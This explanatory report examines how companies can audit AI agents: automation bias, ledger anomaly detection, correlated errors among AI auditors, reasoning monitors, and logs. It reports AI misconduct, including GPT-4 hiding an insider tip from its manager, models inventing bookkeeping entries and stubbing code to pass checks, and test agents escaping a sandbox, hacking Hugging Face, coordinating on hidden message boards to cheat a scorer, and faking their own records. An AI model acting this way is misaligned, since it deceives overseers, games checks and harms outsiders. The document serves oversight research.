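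High profits aren't a reliable warning sign of collusion either. Claude Fable 5 formed price-fixing cartels in most of its runs and still performed worse than expected, according to a summary by the news tracker Distill Intelligence. A board would do better to search its agents' messages to competitors, which software can do quickly whether or not the business is doing well.

Andon Labs has also tested its agents outside simulations. By August 2025 it had installed seven vending machines in the offices of AI companies and similar firms, with agents making all the business decisions (Andon Labs' *Safety Report August 2025* (2025)). Its newer agents include Luna and Mona, which manage physical shops. According to Distill Intelligence, Mona has made sales of 44,000 Swedish kronor, or several thousand dollars, and accepted a loss on one event for publicity. Sales alone don't show whether the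 shop makes money. Human managers also justify unprofitable events as publicity, and an owner can't easily test that argument whether it comes from a person or an AI.

### Mistakes, targets and deception

Boards and auditors have more reason to worry about an agent that misleads the people it works for than about one that deceives a competitor, since deceiving a competitor may make money for the owners. *Large Language Models can Strategically Deceive their Users when Put Under Pressure* (Scheurer, Balesni and Hobbhahn, 2023) reports the best-known early experiment on agents misleading the people they work for.

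Researchers had GPT-4 act as a share trader at an imaginary firm. Its manager wrote that the company was doing badly and needed better results. GPT-4 looked for good trades but found none. Then a colleague told it in confidence about an unannounced merger. GPT-4 knew that the firm disapproved of insider trading, but it often bought the shares anyway. When it reported to its manager, it consistently left out the tip and gave another reason for the trade. The researchers knew the real reason because they had written the tip and could read the reasoning that GPT-4 produced before it acted.

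The researchers designed the situation to be tempting, and GPT-4 is now several generations old, so the experiment can't show how often a current agent would do this at a real company. The 2026 vending results show that newer models can still produce false statements when doing so helps them win. But those results concern suppliers and rivals, and the count of eleven broken agreements doesn't show how often the models broke agreements.

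In the trading experiment, the record of the trade was accurate and only the explanation was false, as with Lehman's Repo 105. The bank's and broker's records would have matched the ledger on what the firm bought and how much it paid.

An agent can also produce wrong accounts because it is incompetent or because it is pursuing a measured target, and the two causes leave different traces. For example, the steel manufacturer's agent might have to make the ledger agree with the bank statement, with $3,000 at issue.

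| What the agent did | What the records show | What would reveal it |
|---|---|---|
| Entered one customer's $3,000 payment twice by mistake | The ledger has $3,000 more than the bank | The reconciliation itself |
| Couldn't explain a $3,000 gap, so invented an expense to close it | The ledger and the bank agree, but the expense has no invoice from outside | Tracing a sample of expenses to the supplier |
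| Paid $3,000 for confidential information and called it market research | The ledger, the bank and the invoice all agree | Asking what the company received, or reading the agent's messages |

The middle row resembles what happened in AccountingBench, where models put false entries in the books against explicit instructions. This would look like fraud if a person did it, but the models may have just carried on until the check passed, without planning to mislead the owner. It is hard to say whether they were being deceptive, because the accounts would look the same in both cases.

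A bookkeeper can reverse an invented expense without knowing why the agent invented it. The reason matters more when the company decides whether to believe the agent's other reports. If the agent was only trying to pass the check, the company could change the check, for instance by rewarding the agent for reporting a gap it can't explain. But if it was hiding something, a new check may just teach it which evidence to supply next time.

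## Experiments on people and AI systems checking AI work

An audit works only if the checker recognises a fault on seeing it. The chance of this is d in the earlier sampling formula. Researchers measure it by planting faults and counting how many a reviewer finds. They have tested people, AI systems and people helped by AI, but seldom professional auditors.

### How many faults people find

In *DiscoveryAgent*, Queen, Ciucă and colleagues (2026) describe an AI system they built to carry out scientific research. They inserted 36 errors that misrepresented the results into a paper about one of the system's projects. Four reviewers had an hour to look for errors, with access to the paper and the code. Between them they reported 21 problems, only one of which matched an inserted error.

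Some of the other 20 may have been real faults that the AI had made by itself. An hour is also a short time to check a research project, and four people are too few to give a reliable rate. Still, the reviewers knew they were looking for errors, while a manager approving routine orders usually isn't looking for any.

People often rely too heavily on automated aids, which psychologists call automation bias. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) distinguishes errors of commission, when people follow bad advice, from errors of omission, when they miss a problem because the aid didn't flag it, and experts make both. *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026) describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, who gave 27 radiologists mammograms with ratings suggested by AI. The suggestion was deliberately wrong in 12 of the 40 cases. Wrong suggestions cut the share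 of correct ratings from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced radiologists, and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones.

*Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found automation bias and four that didn't. Five of the nine used paid online workers on tasks they had no stake in and knew nothing about. The bias was much weaker or absent when experts did tasks from their own jobs. Accountants who have to sign the accounts might therefore do better than the radiologists did, but this is a guess from a few studies.

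The evidence on accountants comes from ordinary work, without planted errors. According to CFO Dive, Jung Ho Choi and Chloe Xie analysed hundreds of thousands of transactions from 79 small and medium-sized companies and surveyed 277 accountants. The AI software they studied gave each classification a confidence score. PYMNTS's *Does Gen AI in Accounting Live up to the Hype?* reports that experienced accountants tended to step in when the score was low, while less experienced ones sometimes accepted entries the software had marked as uncertain. Accountants who used AI finished the monthly statements at least a week sooner, and the quality of the accounts seemed to improve.

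This result is encouraging, but it doesn't give a detection rate, because nobody knew how many wrong entries the accountants had accepted. A confidence score also can't help accountants catch a wrong entry that the software scored highly.

Some professionals have the opposite bias. Moone (2026) writes in *Study* that experienced auditors who don't know AI well may be less inclined to accept information from it. They would be harder to fool, but they might also ignore a correct warning. The people being audited can also trust AI too much. The Wisconsin School of Business describes an experiment in which financial managers had to settle the value of a patent with their auditor. Managers at companies that used AI moved nearly 20% closer to the auditor's figure when it came from an AI system than when it came from a person. They might do little to challenge an AI auditor's mistake.

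Missing information is particularly hard to notice. In *Critical or Compliant?* (2025), researchers showed people AI reasoning with planted flaws, and people detected omissions least often. Those who missed a flaw trusted the model about as much as people who had seen sound reasoning. The directors of UBS and Lehman also had trouble noticing what their reports left out.

*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) argues that if people train an AI on their own judgments, its remaining errors will resemble those that people miss. A company's reviewers could therefore find fewer errors in its agents' work over time partly because the agents had stopped making the kind the reviewers recognise.

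Changing how people review AI work can help them do it better. *Trusting the Tool* cites evidence that people rely less blindly on AI if they have to reach their own decision before seeing its recommendation. Explanations help when checking an answer is much easier than working it out, but otherwise they can make over-reliance worse. Fortune (2024) reports an experiment in which heavy highlighting in AI-written text helped people find more errors and omissions but slowed them down. Lighter highlighting gave the best balance of accuracy and speed. Because these methods take time, a firm that signs 10,000 contracts a day could use them on a sample of a few hundred, but not on every contract.

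### Reading every entry

The main proposal for handling volume is to have software examine everything. International auditing standards already require auditors to test journal entries, the individual postings in a company's ledger. Auditors usually filter the ledger for warning signs, such as very large amounts or entries made at weekends. *Anomaly Detection in General Ledger Data* (2026) points out that these filters find only patterns the auditors know about and can raise many false alarms.

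Newer software learns what an ordinary posting looks like in that ledger, scores every posting by how unusual it is, and lists the most unusual first. The auditor then reads as far down the list as time allows.

Gronewald, Scherer and Mehdiyev (2026), in *Machine learning for journal entry testing*, tested nine such methods on the ledgers of four real companies. They planted five kinds of anomaly, including extreme amounts and postings to accounts that nobody had used before. The largest ledger had 279,975 postings, of which they had altered 4,200, or 1.5%. An auditor who read 100 postings at random would expect to find one or two altered ones. Three of the methods put an average of 98 altered postings among the 100 they ranked first.

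Roughly 96 or more of the 98 anomalies were postings to an unused account, so an auditor who stopped after 100 items would have learned very little about the other four kinds. Another method found only a third as many anomalies, but they were of several kinds, which might be more useful to an auditor who has to cover several risks.

All the methods had trouble with faults that involve more than one entry. On a separate, artificial ledger of 102,429 entries, one of the eight kinds of planted fault was a payment matched to an unrelated transaction. The method that found the most anomalies in its first 1,000 entries ranked its first example of this fault 4,641st. Two simpler methods did better, listing at least one example of all eight kinds within their first 1,386 entries. A third approach fed the auditor's verdicts back into the software, which raised the number of anomalies found per 100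 reviews from 40 to 68. The number of kinds found rose only from 2.7 to 3.0, so the feedback mostly helped the software find more anomalies of the kinds it was already finding.

Planted anomalies stand out because the rest of the ledger is normal. If a company's agent misclassifies every payment of a certain type, the software learns to treat those misclassified payments as normal. An agent that invents an expense to close a gap would probably make it look ordinary. In both cases the software would examine the false entry and pass it.

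Language models can read the contracts and explanations behind the entries, so they have a better chance of noticing when a story makes no sense. In *Automating Financial Statement Audits with Large Language Models* (2025), models rarely flagged errors in correct statements but struggled to locate and correct real ones, especially when there were several. Newer models are more capable, but *AuditFraudBench* (2026) gave strong models from several developers a harder test, based on misleading disclosures and frauds from enforcement cases, and they still showed limited ability to connect the figures, the managers' story and the method of fraud.

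AI reviewers may miss errors that depend on rules they haven't been given. *The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026) reports small code-review tests in which each of five functions contained one planted bug. AI reviewers reliably caught familiar programming mistakes. Other bugs violated only a business convention that the code didn't mention, such as charging a flat rate of tax where the law uses bands. Detection of these ranged from 0% to 100%, depending on how obscure the convention was. An AI auditor might similarly pass a contract that broke a company's unwritten rule about suppliers. The company could easily fix part of this by writing the rule down and giving it to the auditor.

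AI also helps people who do the checking themselves. Queen and colleagues gave a second group of four reviewers an AI audit agent that could search the research project's full record and answer questions about it. These reviewers found an average of 3.5 planted errors each, 14 times as many as the first group, but still missed about nine in ten. In *Who Does What in AI Auditing?* (2026), 71 people tried to provoke failures in AI products, and AI assistance raised the average success rate of their attempts from 4.0% to 14.2%. Thirty people improved, six got worse, and 35 found nothing with or without help.

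### When the auditor shares the agent's mistakes

Accounting firms have to be independent of their clients so that they have no reason to overlook a fault. An AI auditor with no such reason may still miss an agent's fault, because it is prone to the same mistakes as that agent.

Suppose a firm's agents sign 10,000 contracts a day and get 1% of them wrong. If an AI auditor misses one in ten of those errors, 10 faulty contracts a day go undetected. If shared blind spots make the auditor miss six in ten, the number rises to 60.

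The board wouldn't see either number. It would see that the first auditor had caught 90 faulty contracts and the second 40, and it might conclude that the second firm's agents were more careful. Adding another auditor might not help. If its misses had nothing to do with the first one's, it would reduce 10 undetected faults to one. If it missed exactly the same faults, the board would have two clean reports instead of one, but all 60 faults would remain undetected.

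*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often AI models make the same mistakes. It compared pairs of models on multiple-choice questions that both had answered wrongly. Among 71 models on one leaderboard, pairs chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, while random choices would have matched a third of the time. Among 349 models on another leaderboard, the figure was 42%, compared with 13% for random choices.

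Buying the auditor from a different developer gives only limited protection against shared errors. Other things being equal, two models from the same company agreed on wrong answers more often than two from different companies, by about 7 percentage points on one leaderboard and 2 on the other. More accurate models also shared more errors, even when they came from different companies. A Google model and a model from the company Writer gave the same answer on 99.9% of the questions both got wrong, although Kim and colleagues knew of no public connection between them.

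An auditor that works out its own answer and compares it with the agent's misses an error only if it gives the same wrong answer. The share of errors it misses therefore depends on how often it is wrong when the agent is, as well as on these percentages. With 60% agreement on wrong answers, the auditor would miss six in ten of the agent's errors only if it got every one of those questions wrong itself. With 87% agreement, getting about seven in ten of them wrong would be enough.

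The higher figure comes from a more recent test, reported in *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), in which models that failed a question picked the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote among 15 models gave 84.3% correct answers, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, but a majority vote discards a correct answer that only one model gives. A company could instead send a person any item on which one model disagrees with the rest, though that person might have a lot to read.

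Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, developed a more exact measure of how alike two models are. Accurate models agree often simply because both are right, so the measure subtracts the agreement that chance would produce:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Take two models that each answer 90% of four-option questions correctly. If they were independent, both would be right 81% of the time and would pick the same wrong option about 0.3% of the time, so chance agreement is about 81.3%. If they actually agree 90% of the time, κ is about 0.46. A κ of 0 means no more agreement than between independent models, and 1 means perfect agreement. (The full measure also uses the probability that each model gives to each option.)

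Goel and colleagues compared 130 models and found that κ rose with accuracy. This worried them because people are likely to hand more checking to AI as its mistakes get harder to find. They also had nine models judge the written answers of 39 models without an answer key. All nine gave higher marks to models that resembled them, even after allowing for how accurate those models were. For example, one of Alibaba's Qwen models marked 71% of a smaller Qwen model's answers as correct, and 67% of the answers from one of Meta's Llama models. On multiple-choice versions of the same questions, the smaller Qwen had scored 41% and the Llama 51%.

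Most of this evidence comes from older models answering exam questions. Shared errors might matter less in accounting, because an auditor with a bank statement has more evidence than a judge relying on memory. They might also matter more, because interpreting invoices and contracts requires more judgment than choosing between four options.

Very high measured agreement can also be misleading. In *Can You Trust Your Finance Agent?* (2026), an AI judge marked each item three times and gave the same verdict on all but 4 of 1,080. The study takes this only as a sign that the judge is consistent, since it didn't test a different kind of judge. The research organisation Gradient Institute likewise advises treating agreement between agents as something to test.

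A board can test its AI auditor by planting known errors in the agents' real output and counting how many the auditor reports. Kim and colleagues similarly recommend checking every pairing of judge and model against known correct answers. People have to choose the planted errors, so the test may leave out mistakes that nobody has thought of. It may also need many cases. *We Fixed the Scorer First* (2026) tested several arrangements of AI code reviewers on eight cases with planted defects, and even a difference between 22 finds out of 24 and 18 out of 24 could have been chance.

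A bank's confirmation or a count of the steel is probably more reliable than a second model, because it is unlikely to be wrong about the same items as the first model. Without such checks, auditing the AI auditors, as people do early in Christiano's scenario, may achieve little.

### Checking an agent that knows more

An auditor can also fail because the agent it is checking is better at the job. Kim and colleagues found that when one model judges another without an answer key, it overrates models less accurate than itself and underrates more accurate ones. It accepts wrong answers that it would also have given and rejects right answers that it would have missed.

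Suppose an agent gets 95 of 100 accounting questions right, and its auditor would get 80 right and also get the agent's five errors wrong. The auditor wrongly rejects 15 correct answers. If it shares three of the agent's five wrong answers, in line with the 60% figure, it accepts those three and flags the other two. It therefore raises 17 alarms, only two of them real, and misses three of the five errors. A manager who investigated the first ten alarms might well find no errors and stop reading the alarms. If the company instead changed the agent until the auditor was satisfied, its accounts would get worse.

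This example assumes that the auditor checks the work by redoing it, but checking work is often easier than doing it. An auditor of limited ability can confirm that a payment arrived without understanding the negotiation that led to it. The gap in ability matters most for estimates and strategy, which can't be tested quickly.

A weaker model can also have information that a stronger one lacks. In another experiment, Goel and colleagues trained larger models on examples labelled by small ones. The larger models started at 75.1% accuracy on average, while the small ones were at 79.2% because they had already been trained on each task. After training on the imperfect labels, the larger models reached 82.5%, and they gained most when the two models were least alike. The result supports using specialised auditors, but it provides little evidence about checking an agent that is better at everything.

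Deliberately hidden faults are harder still to find. In *Auditors Struggle to Catch Sabotage In End-to-End Transcripts of AI Safety Research* (2026), two of the strongest current models each identified only about half of such faults, even counting partial identifications. Groups of people also identified about half when their findings were pooled.

### Written reasoning as an audit trail

Many AI models write out their reasoning before they act, and an auditor might hope to use this text as the agent's own account of why it did something. This sometimes works, as in the insider-trading experiment described earlier, where the agent mentioned the secret tip in its reasoning but left it out of its report to the manager.

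*Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability* (2026) distinguishes faithful reasoning from monitorable reasoning, which are easy to confuse. Reasoning is faithful if it reflects the computation that produced the answer. It is monitorable if someone reading it can tell what the auditor needs to know. An agent might give a muddled account of how it compared steel suppliers but always mention when it was about to split an order to avoid an approval limit, which would be good enough for an auditor looking for split orders. Another agent might describe its forecast faithfully but in terms that no accountant could follow.

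A company would therefore need to test both. With an agent, the record can fail in more ways, because the agent's actions might not match its reasoning and the monitor might miss those actions.

A written explanation can also make a checker less critical. *Quality Without Usefulness* (2026) reports an experiment in which GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1, both now old models, had to recognise when another system's predictions were unreliable because the data differed from its training data. They were right 30% of the time without a written explanation and 15% with one. An auditor, human or AI, would do better to look at the transaction before the agent's reasons.

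The record could also lose its value when a supplier updates the model. *Efficient Reasoning Training Does Not Always Harm CoT Faithfulness and Monitorability* (2026) found that training a model to reason more briefly need not make its reasoning less useful for oversight, but the models tested were too weak for the long, many-step tasks that a company's agents do. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) warns that monitoring may become much less useful if models learn to control what they write in their reasoning, or begin to reason in a form that people can't read. It suggests letting outside evaluators test how reliably a monitor that reads the reasoning catches deception. A company could repeat a simpler version of that test after every update.

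Auditors could treat an agent's written reasoning as they treat an employee's explanation, which tells them where to look but isn't enough by itself.

Researchers can sometimes use a model's internal states to estimate whether its answer is wrong. *Confidently Wrong* (2026) tested small programs, called probes, that do this. On one set of financial questions, the probes identified confident calculation errors better than signals in the model's output did. On another set, the output signals did better for all three models tested. These were small models whose developers publish their inner workings. A company that rents a closed model couldn't normally use such probes itself.

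### Logs, reruns and long interviews

In some ways an AI agent is easier to investigate than an employee, because it can log every step. Queen and colleagues tested how much such logs help an auditor. They took 50 claims that their research system had made and falsified 25 of them to make the results look better. They asked an AI auditor to find the false claims and scored it with F1, a number between 0 and 1 that is high only if the auditor finds most of the false claims and most of its accusations are correct. The auditor scored 0.965 with the system's logs and 0.268 with the report alone.

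How the log was organized also mattered. AI auditors did worse with the records of two other research systems, even though the evidence was usually there. In one case, somebody had raised a figure in a report from 44.3% to 58.7%, and only three of six auditors noticed, because the true number was in a separate file that the summary only pointed to. In another, all three auditors missed that somebody had removed a warning from a report, because the evidence for it was scattered across several experiments. A company that keeps everything in one enormous folder could have a complete audit trail that its auditor can't follow.

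Queen and colleagues were testing their own product, and the false claims contradicted an accurate record. Logs would be much less useful if an agent could write false entries in them. A company can reduce that risk by having separate software record what an agent does, such as the emails it sends and the payments it makes.

A company can also restore an agent to an earlier state, which it can't do with an employee. In one project, an audit agent discovered that the research system had downloaded test data it had been told to avoid. The researchers traced this to one round of work, restored the system to its state before that round, blocked the source and ran the research again. This is easier in research than in business, because restoring a purchasing agent doesn't cancel the contracts it has signed since.

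Rerunning a decision may not reproduce the mistake. Anthropic found that the longer models reason and act, the less consistent their errors become. An investigator might need to rerun the decision a hundred times. If the agent chose an expensive steel supplier in three of those runs, the original choice was probably chance. If it did so in 95, something in its instructions or training favours that supplier. This inconsistency can also help an auditor, because errors that vary from run to run show up as disagreements, while an error repeated in every run would not.

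Old records may become more valuable as auditors improve. In *Can You Trust Your Finance Agent?*, the researchers kept the agent's final answers so that a different model could mark them later without rerunning the agent. A company could have a better auditor re-examine its 2026 contracts in 2028. This would be too late to prevent losses that had already happened, but it might still find a ruinous clause before anyone used it.

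Agents will also answer questions for as long as an auditor wants to ask them. One of Queen and colleagues' reviewers doubted an error that the audit agent had reported and pointed to a figure in the paper. The agent then explained the difference between two quantities and correctly withdrew its claim. But the shop agents at the *Wall Street Journal* also gave in when people showed them forged documents.

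AI may also be able to help check an agent's answers. In *Building a future Digital audit workforce*, Schreyer and Willig (2026) of the Swiss Federal Audit Office describe agents that can use outside data sources while they work. An audit agent with its own connection to the company's bank could compare the payments the purchasing agent reported with the money that left the account.

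## What companies, regulators and surveys report now

In the experiments described above, researchers usually chose the faults and reviewers often knew to look for them. Company records show how much checking people do in their everyday work once AI has multiplied the amount there is to check. The best such records come from software development, because programmers' tools log every change, comment and approval.

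### More code, and less of it read

A programmer who wants to change a company's software usually submits a pull request, a proposed change that colleagues can read, comment on and approve before it merges into the main code. Their approval serves much the same purpose as the manager's approval of the steel order.

In June 2025 the technology chief of a mid-sized software company told its engineers to use AI to merge twice as many pull requests within a year. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) analysed 196,212 pull requests from 802 developers there. By April 2026 the average active developer was submitting 44.3 a month, 2.09 times as many as in early 2025. The company labelled about 90% of them as written by AI.

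The number of pull requests grew 3.1 times, but the number of people reviewing them grew only 1.5 times, so each reviewer had about twice as many to handle. The company closed the gap mostly with AI reviewers.

| Share of pull requests | Before | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewed by at least one person | 89% | 68% |
| Received a written comment from a human reviewer | about 39% | about 21% |
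| Approved by a person without comment | about 50% | about 50% |
| Reviewed by AI | about 19% | about 84% |
| Merged | 91% | 85% |

Reviewers commented on more pull requests than before, but the number that no person reviewed grew faster. For every 100 pull requests the company once handled, it later handled 310. The number that received a written comment from a reviewer rose from about 39 to about 65, while the number that no person reviewed rose from about 11 to about 99. Pull requests had also become longer, so the amount of unread code probably grew even more.

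An owner who looked only at the company's chosen measure, merged pull requests, would have seen output double. The share of pull requests that merged fell only slightly, but this is weak evidence of quality, because a reviewer who approves everything also produces a high merge rate.

Reverts are better evidence. A revert undoes an earlier change, usually because something went wrong. If lax review had let through much more broken code, programmers should have reverted more changes, but the share of pull requests that were reverts fell slightly. Programmers were also no more likely to submit a bug fix than a new feature in the two weeks after merging AI-written code.

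The revert rate can stay flat while faults go unnoticed. The number of bug fixes per developer also rose 2.6 times, faster than pull requests overall, and He and colleagues could not tell whether the fixes repaired old code or new AI-written code. They found no sign of a sudden drop in quality but could not rule out slower damage. Similar checks would miss a ruinous clause in a contract, because nobody cancels the contract until a claim arrives.

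Reviewers don't seem to have neglected AI-written code more than other code. He and colleagues compared pull requests by the same author in the same month, adjusting for size, and found that those written by AI were about as likely as others to get a human review. They also received about 9% more human comments and took about 20% longer to merge after the first human review. The problem was the volume of changes, and the company could have set a minimum for human review alongside its output target and decided in advance which changes could be merged without it.

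This was one company, with generous AI budgets and a strong push to use them. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) covers 224 organisations that develop AI or have notable AI projects. People reviewed about 80% of pull requests without traceable AI use throughout the period. The rate for AI-assisted pull requests was typically about 8 percentage points lower, but this gap disappeared when results were weighted by contributor, which suggests that a few very prolific contributors caused most of it. Among "fleet operators", apparently people who run many agents at once, the review rate fell below 30%. It was still about 40% in projects that were active throughout, and had been about 50% in early 2024.

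Review rates are lower still in open-source software, which anyone can inspect. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (2026) examined 33,596 pull requests written by agents in popular projects and found no recorded review for 61% of them. Agents also wrote 72% of the review comments, so some of the other 39% may have had no human reviewer either. Somebody may have read a change without leaving a comment, but an auditor can't use an unrecorded review as evidence that a control worked.

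Reviewers may also be least careful with AI-written code from outsiders, which should get the most care. *On Autopilot?* (2026) found that when people used AI to write code for projects they didn't own, their contributions passed faster and with less scrutiny than those of core members. When the code was written without AI, outsiders waited longer than core members. However, *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) found that pull requests from four of the five agents it studied drew more comments on average than human ones, even though agents' work merged faster, possibly because the agents took on smaller and better-defined tasks.

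### A million lines in 11 days

Bun is a widely used tool for running JavaScript programs. Its 535,496 lines of code were written in Zig, a programming language that leaves programmers to manage the computer's memory themselves, and memory mistakes kept causing crashes. Bun's creator, Jarred Sumner, wanted to move it to Rust, a language that prevents many of these mistakes. He estimated that a small team would need a year.

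*Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes how Sumner did the rewrite in 11 days in May 2026, using up to 64 copies of Claude at once. At their fastest, the copies wrote about 1,300 lines a minute. The final change added more than a million lines. At 500 lines an hour, one person would need about 2,000 hours, or a working year, just to read it.

Sumner spent about three hours discussing with Claude how to translate the code, tried the method on 3 files, and then extended it to all 1,448. For each piece of work, one copy of Claude wrote the code and at least two others looked for faults. The reviewers saw only the change itself, without the writer's reasoning, and were told to assume it was wrong. Sumner read samples of the output rather than all of it, and when he found a recurring mistake, he changed Claude's instructions instead of correcting the code by hand.

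One of these mistakes resembles the invented bookkeeping entries in AccountingBench. When Sumner asked for code that would compile into a working program, Claude replaced some of the difficult functions with empty ones and added long comments justifying its workarounds. Sumner told the reviewers to reject any workaround that needed a paragraph of explanation, and the problem stopped within a few hours.

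The reviewers ran on the same model as the writers, so they probably shared some blind spots. The stronger check was Bun's existing test suite, which contains about a million checks of how the program behaves. It was written in a third language, so it could test the old and new versions the same way. According to The Pragmatic Engineer's *What can we learn from Bun's rapid Rust rewrite with AI?*, the agents finished the translation in about two days. Most of the remaining time went on making the result compile and pass the tests.

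This is good evidence that one person can supervise far more work than they can read. But Sumner works for Anthropic, which makes Claude and bought Bun in December 2025, and the task suited the method unusually well because the old version of Bun already defined the right answer. A steel manufacturer could use the same approach to replace its bookkeeping software, by running last year's transactions through both systems and comparing the accounts. It couldn't use this approach to judge whether a new contract is a good one, because it would have no old version to compare against.

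### How long AI developers took to notice

AI developers have more expertise and better logs than most companies that use agents, so their own incidents are a useful test of how quickly anyone notices a problem. The incidents also show how people respond to warnings. They don't show how often a purchasing agent would misbehave, because the agents were in tests, training or research rather than running a company's finances, and some had been told to look for security flaws with their usual safeguards switched off.

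The largest incident involved Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its models could exploit security flaws, in an environment that was supposed to be cut off from the internet. The agents got out and broke into Hugging Face's systems between 11 and 13 July. METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems, reported in its *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that about 1,200 agents that should have been isolated from one another exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 joined the attack. It concluded that the agents were mainly trying to find out how the test's automatic scorer worked so that they could cheat it.

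OpenAI acknowledges in its technical report on the incident that it had several chances to notice earlier. Around 26 May, one of its teams saw an agent using an improvised message board and agents reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alarm. The staff who investigated found the message board but advised that the test did not need to stop. On 5 July, after a server failed, they discovered that agents had taken administrator control of it. They repaired the weakness and wiped the server, and the tests resumed on 7 July. The next day, agents built another message board.

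According to OpenAI's report, the leaders responsible for handling incidents had not realised what the messages between agents meant. The company's monitoring did raise alarms, but nobody put together what different teams had seen, much as nobody at UBS added up the positions.

Hugging Face reported in its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, that it had detected and analysed the intrusion itself, largely with its own AI. The next day, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether its data was safe. OpenAI discovered that its own agents were responsible only on 20 July, while investigating a separate alarm. According to Willison's *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (2026), when OpenAI asked Hugging Face to cancel some stolen passwords, it learned that Hugging Face had already done so.

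Two other incidents became public soon afterwards. OpenAI's agents had also used a German wiki as a message board. When the site's moderators were deleting the agents' pages in June, one agent posted a workaround for the others, according to Fortune (2026). OpenAI acknowledged this on 5 September, after Reuters had reported it. Satter, the Reuters journalist, wrote that OpenAI officials had known for weeks. In the other incident, an agent created fake identities during a test by the UK's AI Security Institute. The institute did not name the agent's developer, but Anthropic confirmed that the agent was its own, according to The Star's *OpenAI, Anthropic AI agents implicated in new security breaches* (2026).

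| What the agents did | When the developer knew | When it told the public | Who noticed first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left one another messages and reached the internet during training at OpenAI, May 2026 | About 26 May | 5 August | An OpenAI team |
| Took control of an OpenAI server, 26 June | Partly on 27 June, more fully on 5 July | August (it told the software's maker on 6 July) | OpenAI's monitoring tools |
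| Broke into Hugging Face, 11–13 July | 20 July | 21 July | Hugging Face |
| Used a German wiki as a message board | Weeks before 5 September | 5 September | The wiki's moderators, by June |
| Created fake identities in a UK government test | By 5 August, when Anthropic was still seeking details | By 5 August | Apparently the AI Security Institute |

OpenAI discovered its part in the Hugging Face attack nine days after the first break-in and told the public a day later. It knew about the May messages and the German wiki for weeks or months before saying anything. Better monitoring would have sped up discovery but not disclosure, which depended on what people chose to reveal.

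Outsiders noticed three of the five incidents first. That share may overstate how often companies miss what their agents do, because the public is less likely to hear about problems that companies find and fix themselves. Still, outsiders noticed these three because the agents had touched something that belonged to someone else. If an agent harmed only its own company's shareholders, no third party would have that reason to complain.

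The attack also moved faster than any committee could act. Once the agents could run commands on one Hugging Face machine, they took less than 13 hours to gain administrator control over several groups of machines. OpenAI argues in its report that the safeguards on its commercial products would have recognised this activity as unsafe. That is plausible, but it is the company's own judgment, and those safeguards were off during the test.

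On 4 August 2026, several American state attorneys general demanded all of OpenAI's material on how it discovered the intrusion (*MultiState Letter to OpenAI re Hugging Face*, 2026). Shareholders of a Delaware company would find it much harder to get such records, because the 2025 amendment limits what they can inspect mostly to formal documents.

### How three people read 70,000 messages

OpenAI invited two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, to investigate the agents' behaviour. The researchers spent six days at OpenAI's offices over three visits. OpenAI gave them the contents of the message board and about 1,300 transcripts, each recording one agent's actions and reasoning.

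One person could in principle have read all 70,000 messages in about 580 hours, at 30 seconds each. The transcripts would have taken far longer, because many ran to millions of tokens, the word fragments that AI models process. If the transcripts averaged only one million tokens, or roughly 750,000 words, one person reading 250 words a minute would need more than 30 working years to read them all.

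The investigators had AI agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol do most of the reading, and these agents often managed teams of other agents. The agents searched the transcripts for patterns and picked out short passages for people to read. Together they wrote well over a thousand pages of analysis. The investigators estimate that the work used about $400,000 of computing, which OpenAI provided free.

METR acknowledged that this analysis was unreliable. One agent left out a large amount of data when preparing a chart, and the investigators didn't notice for some time. Another reported nonexistent differences between two datasets. The agents also tended to adopt the viewpoint of whichever agent they were reading about. For example, one agent they read about had submitted malicious code to Hugging Face under an innocent description, and their analysis didn't clearly say that this was deceptive.

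GPT-5.6 Sol had also taken part in the attack, accounting for about 5% of the agents. The investigators found no sign that it had lied to them, but weren't confident they would have caught it if it had. An AI-run firm whose auditor used the same model as its agents would have the same problem.

To find out whether OpenAI's transcripts were complete, the investigators used a method auditors use to look for missing items. They picked 100 messages at random from the board and tried to trace each to the agent that wrote it. They concluded that their transcripts covered the agents responsible for well over 95% of the relevant messages.

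The investigators' findings depended heavily on how complete their records were. On the first two visits they worked with about 285 transcripts that OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the attack. On the third they received a much fuller set. Greenblatt, the Redwood researcher who did most of the transcript analysis, wrote afterwards that they learned only then how the agents had organised themselves and that some had falsified parts of their own records. If the investigation had ended after two visits, its report would have missed much of what happened, and readers would have had no way to tell.

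At least 96 transcripts, about 7%, contained results that an agent had deliberately faked. All the fakes the investigators found were small, obvious trials, and they saw no sign that any agent had succeeded in rewriting its past record. But their detection software missed several fakes, and better ones would be harder to find. The agents faked results because they believed someone would read their transcripts and mark them down for cheating, but OpenAI had set up no such check. This is a warning to any company that plans to rely on its agents' logs, because some agents may tamper with the evidence if they expect an audit.

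The investigators also lacked some of the freedom an auditor of company accounts would have. They had agreed with OpenAI on seven questions, which did not include how well its safeguards had worked. OpenAI set the dates they could examine and could remove non-public information from the report. It did not pay them, and METR stands by its findings. But METR also wrote that its wish not to discourage companies from inviting outsiders in future affected some drafting decisions. The investigators could not run the main model themselves because OpenAI had restricted access to it after the attack. According to The Decoder, METR had argued shortly before agreeing to these terms that investigators should be able to run every model involved, read complete transcripts and interview staff.

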